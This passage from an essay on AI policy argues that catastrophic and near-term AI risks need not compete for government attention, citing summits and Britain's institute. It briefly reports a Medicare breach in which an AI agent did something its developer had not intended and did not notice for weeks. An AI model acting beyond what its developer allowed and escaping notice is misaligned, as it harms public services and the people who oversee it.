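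Ministers have limited time and money, so attention could still be scarce in government even if it isn't among survey participants. Britain's decision to drop bias from its institute's work partly supports the critics, but the later summits focused less on catastrophe and more on jobs and access, so neither catastrophic risks nor more immediate concerns have consistently displaced the other.

Some measures would help with both kinds of risk. The Medicare breach was a present harm to a public service, and it was also a small case of an AI agent doing something its developer had not intended and did not notice for weeks. An Australian official who receives a report of a similar incident will be able to ask the company to fix it without first deciding which kind of risk it poses.
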